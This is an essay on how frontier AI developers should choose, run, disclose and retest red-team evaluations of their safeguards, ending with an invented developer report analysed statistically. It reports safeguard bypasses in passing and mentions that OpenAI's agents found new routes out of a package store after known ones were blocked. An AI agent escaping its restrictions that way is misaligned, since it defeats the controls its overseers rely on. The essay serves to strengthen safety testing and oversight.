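The research organisation GovAI has published a fuller proposal for one kind of misuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* has four principles: make companies comparable, account for how each model is deployed, treat safeguards as changing, and preserve legitimate science. Its seven recommendations follow from these:

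1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often safeguards block harmless requests.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. Specify how safeguards must strengthen as the model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even within one risk tier.
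5. Report how the company reassesses its safeguards after new findings.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other oversight wherever that access relaxes the model's restrictions.

Shared benchmarks would make it easier to compare companies, but a well-known benchmark has the same weakness as the fixed attack lists that made defences look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke those defences. Part of the benchmark would need to be hidden and changed regularly. The second and third recommendations seem more valuable, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its classifiers showed.

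The proposal is incomplete by its own account, since today's evaluations mostly neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines composite "safeguard levels" that would combine all the parts and show whether a deployment is adequately protected against different attackers. A composite can hide a weak part behind several strong ones, so the weakest part that an attacker could exploit on its own should limit the level.

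Outside reviews also vary in how much assurance they give, mostly because reviewers have different levels of access. Someone who reads only the company's report can check its reasoning but not its tests. An evaluator who can test the model, as SecureBio did, may find failures that the company missed. An evaluator with access to code, records and staff can also learn which tests the company considered and dropped. Only this last level gives much assurance about the choice of scenarios, because most evidence of a bad choice is in unpublished plans and results.

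Anthropic's three tiers follow a similar order. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without permission, and those in the third work almost like employees. The third tier costs the most and exposes the most trade secrets. It makes the most sense when a model is much more capable than the last one or when a release depends on the evaluator's findings.

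Even evaluators with full access can't examine everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He has seen auditors of large systems make real discoveries in the areas they had time to reach, but he calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He would still rather have the six researchers than none. His complaint is a good reason to make evaluators list what they didn't examine as well as what they did.

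Work on security audits also specifies what must happen after a failure, which proposals about AI evaluation often leave vague. For instance, Gekker and colleagues' specification for state-level tests includes deadlines for repairs and a retest.

### Before the tests

None of these laws or proposals sets a complete standard for developers that test only some attacks. The seven requirements below are inferred from the failures and testing theory already described, and no regulator has adopted them as a set.

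A developer should write down its rule for choosing scenarios before testing begins, and either publish it or lodge it with somebody who can't change it. The 21 scenarios in *Adaptive Adversaries* illustrate why the timing matters. If an evaluator drew five of them by lot, the chance that all five would come from the nine where attackers succeeded less than 20% of the time is

126 / 20,349 ≈ 0.006

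or about one in 160. (The numbers are the ways of choosing five from nine and five from 21.) An evaluator who chose after seeing the results could get five such scenarios every time. The two would report similarly low success rates, and a reader could distinguish them only by knowing when and how they chose.

Publishing the rule might help attackers, who could try the attacks it leaves untested. That is a reason to file it with a regulator instead. A company that distrusts regulators could publish a digital fingerprint of the document containing the rule, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text, and release the document later.

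A rigid plan could also stop a red team from following a promising lead. CAISI's specialists found their attack on ChatGPT Agent by returning to two flaws that had looked useless, and the rules should allow that. The team can add scenarios during the test as long as the report marks them as additions.

The developer should then list what it excluded and why. The reason matters because each one needs different evidence:

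| Reason for leaving a scenario out | What the developer should have to show |
|---|---|
| It is impossible | A technical explanation, such as the lack of any network connection |
| A harder scenario covers it | Evidence that the tested scenario really is harder to defend against in every relevant way |
| It is too dangerous to run | The proxy it used instead, and why success at the real harm would be no easier |
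| It is unlikely | Intelligence about attackers, and why they wouldn't switch to it |
| Testing it would cost too much | Only an admission that nobody tested it |

If it's true, the last reason is the most defensible of the five, because it implies nothing about safety, whereas calling an attack "unlikely" implies a good deal and is often just as much of a guess.

Listing the groups of scenarios that were excluded is enough. A list of every excluded scenario would be far too long for misuse, where the possible requests are endless. In the insider grid of 720 cells, the evaluator excluded scenarios by role, asset and aim, so a page or two could record all the exclusions.

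A better objection is that disclosure could be hazardous, since a list of biological pathways that a company hasn't tested could help someone get around its safeguards. The company could therefore publish only the number of pathways it excluded and the kinds of reasons for excluding them, and give the full list to a regulator or cleared evaluator. Under SB 53, a company that redacts a required document must already "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

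An outside reviewer can check that companies don't abuse their freedom to redact. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. The public couldn't see the redacted passages but could learn whether METR thought Anthropic was right to remove them.

### During the tests

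As in the example safety case, the people who build and run the defences shouldn't know the scenarios in advance. They need the details afterwards to fix any weaknesses, so the developer should reveal each scenario to them once the testers have scored it, and then stop counting it as a hidden test. Replacing the revealed scenarios takes a lot of work. If the defenders see 20 every three months, someone has to write 80 new ones a year, and some of those will be worse than the ones they replace. Developers could share the work by exchanging scenarios through a trusted third party, though a weakness common to several companies would then need careful handling.

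Secrecy also creates a safety problem in tests on live systems, because a security team that believes an attack is real might shut down a service or call the police. A few senior people outside that team need to know about the test and be able to stop it, as in the European bank tests.

An independent party should add scenarios of its own, choosing some by judgement and drawing others by lot from the excluded list. Judgement is better for finding weaknesses. The lottery does something that the developer's own tests can't, which is to check whether it was right to exclude what it did. Suppose one in ten of the excluded scenarios would succeed. The chance that 20 random draws reveal at least one is

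1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If all 20 attacks fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of excluded scenarios that would succeed is about 14%. This guarantee is weak and applies only to attackers about as good as the testers, but it is much better than having no evidence about hundreds of untested scenarios.

If each scenario takes 60 hours at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, 20 extra scenarios would cost $240,000. That might be too much for a small start-up, but it is only about 0.05% of annual revenue for a company at $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's main duties. Cost is a more serious objection for tests that imitate state attackers, because a single scenario can take months. The independent party may be able to add only one or two of those.

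Independence is harder to ensure. An evaluator that wants more work from the developer may choose easy scenarios, and nobody can detect this from the results alone. The EU Code requires signatories to explain why they chose their evaluator, which helps a little. It would be better for a regulator to assign an evaluator from an approved list, at the developer's expense. The developer could still object to an evaluator that works for a competitor.

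### In the report

The report should describe the effort behind each result, including failures. It should give the number of testers and their skills, the hours they spent, the access they had, the AI systems and computing budget they used, and how many attempts they made. It should also describe near misses and scenarios the team started but abandoned.

AISI's experts broke the system in ten minutes. A developer that gave its red team only five minutes could have truthfully announced that the same system had withstood expert testing.

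Hours from different kinds of test aren't directly comparable, so nobody should rank companies by their totals. The figures are still worth publishing, because readers who have the details of the tests can allow for the differences. If precise figures would help criminals plan their budgets, a company can publish ranges and give a regulator the exact numbers.

The developer should also state which attackers the tests covered, separately for misuse, outside attack and its own staff. It could describe outside attackers using RAND's five classes. It should describe staff by their role and access, because "OC3" may mean either a gang or an employee with a grudge. For misuse, it might specify a novice with a certain budget, as in the example safety case.

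Each statement needs to name both the attacker the developer claims to stop and the attacker its red team could imitate. A company might design its defences to stop OC4 attackers but test them with a team of ten over three months. If it reported only the OC4 target, readers would think the evidence was far stronger than it is.

Any label risks giving false comfort, because journalists and customers will repeat "secure to OC3" and leave out the qualifications that follow. A label with an expiry date would be harder to misuse, particularly if the developer also had to name the strongest attacker it had *not* tested against. But a company that wants to mislead will still find a way, whether or not it uses labels.

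### After the tests

The last requirement is a set of triggers for retesting, fixed in advance. The EU Code contains a partial set. A signatory must update its report if, for example, the model gets new tools or becomes more capable, a serious incident or near miss occurs, or new developments undermine the "external validity" of its evaluations (how well they reflect the real world). For its most capable models, it must normally provide an update at least every six months.

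Developers should also retest when an attack starts to take much less effort, such as when an AI agent is released that can do in a day what used to take an expert three months. After any repair, testers should repeat the attack that worked and then try new attacks on the same part of the system. The new attacks are needed because, after OpenAI blocked the known routes out of its package store in July 2026, its agents soon found others.

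Companies will object that they change their models and filters constantly, so these triggers would never let them stop testing. Continuous testing is roughly right for automated tests, and OpenAI's teams of AI attackers already work much like this. A company could use human red teams only for changes above a size it defines beforehand, and on fixed dates every few months in case many small changes add up.

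For each trigger, the developer should also commit in advance to a consequence, such as restricting the affected feature, if the retest is late or goes badly. Otherwise, a company under pressure to keep a popular product running can repeatedly postpone the retest.

### One company's report

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a hypothetical developer might promise. It draws mainly on the EU Code and, to a lesser extent, on company policies and SB 53. The following report is an invented example of what a company might later claim.

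Larkfield, an AI developer, releases a model and announces that expert red teams, including an independent assessor, tried 60 attack scenarios and that its defences stopped 58. It has since fixed both weaknesses. The announcement is accurate, and a 97% success rate sounds excellent.

| Evidence | What the full report contains | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | A reasonable rule, dated three weeks after testing began | No, because Larkfield could have written it to fit the results |
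| Exclusions | 340 of 400 candidates left out: 150 as unlikely, 110 as covered by harder scenarios, 50 as too dangerous, 30 without a reason | Partly, but the 110 need evidence that the tested scenarios were harder |
| Secrecy from defenders | Misuse requests kept secret, but security staff saw the theft scenarios two weeks early | Only for misuse |
| Independent additions | The assessor chose six of the 60 scenarios | Partly, because the assessor never saw the excluded list |
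| Effort | 540 hours on Larkfield's 54 scenarios and 360 on the assessor's six | Yes |
| Attackers covered | "Sophisticated attackers" | No |
| Retesting | Every year or after a "major" change | No, because "major" has no definition and nobody retested the repairs |

The full report also reveals that both successful attacks were among the assessor's six scenarios. Larkfield's defences therefore stopped all 54 attacks that Larkfield chose and only four of the six that somebody else chose. If every scenario had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of both successes landing among those six would be

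15 / 1,770 ≈ 0.008

or less than 1%. Larkfield may have avoided its weak spots, perhaps without realising it. But the assessor's team also worked for 60 hours on each scenario, while Larkfield's spent ten. Perhaps Larkfield's own scenarios would have succeeded as well if anyone had tried for longer.

The assessor could investigate by spending 60 hours on each of ten scenarios from Larkfield's list. If those attacks work as often as the assessor's did, about one time in three, the chance that all ten fail is only about 2%. Ten failures would therefore suggest that Larkfield had picked scenarios that were easier to defend against, while several successes would suggest that its testers had given up too early.

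Even 60 hours is only a week and a half of full-time work for one person, while RAND's OC2 attacker has several weeks. So Larkfield hasn't produced evidence that it can stop an OC2 attacker from stealing the weights, let alone "sophisticated attackers".

That leaves the 340 exclusions, of which 290 are safe to test. If the assessor tests 20 of these, chosen at random, and two succeed, the best estimate is that about 29 of the 290 would work. But at 60 hours each, testing 20 would take 1,200 hours, a third more than the whole original exercise. Larkfield could reasonably ask for ten instead. If all ten failed, it would have to report an upper bound of 26% on the share of the 290 that would work, compared with 14% if all 20 had been tested and failed.

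Until somebody does this work, Larkfield could make its announcement more accurate by saying that attackers succeeded in two of the six scenarios an outsider chose, with 60 hours for each, and in none of the 54 it chose itself, with ten hours for each. It could add that it has repaired both weaknesses but hasn't retested them, and that it left out 340 other scenarios. Larkfield could publish all of this without describing any attacks.
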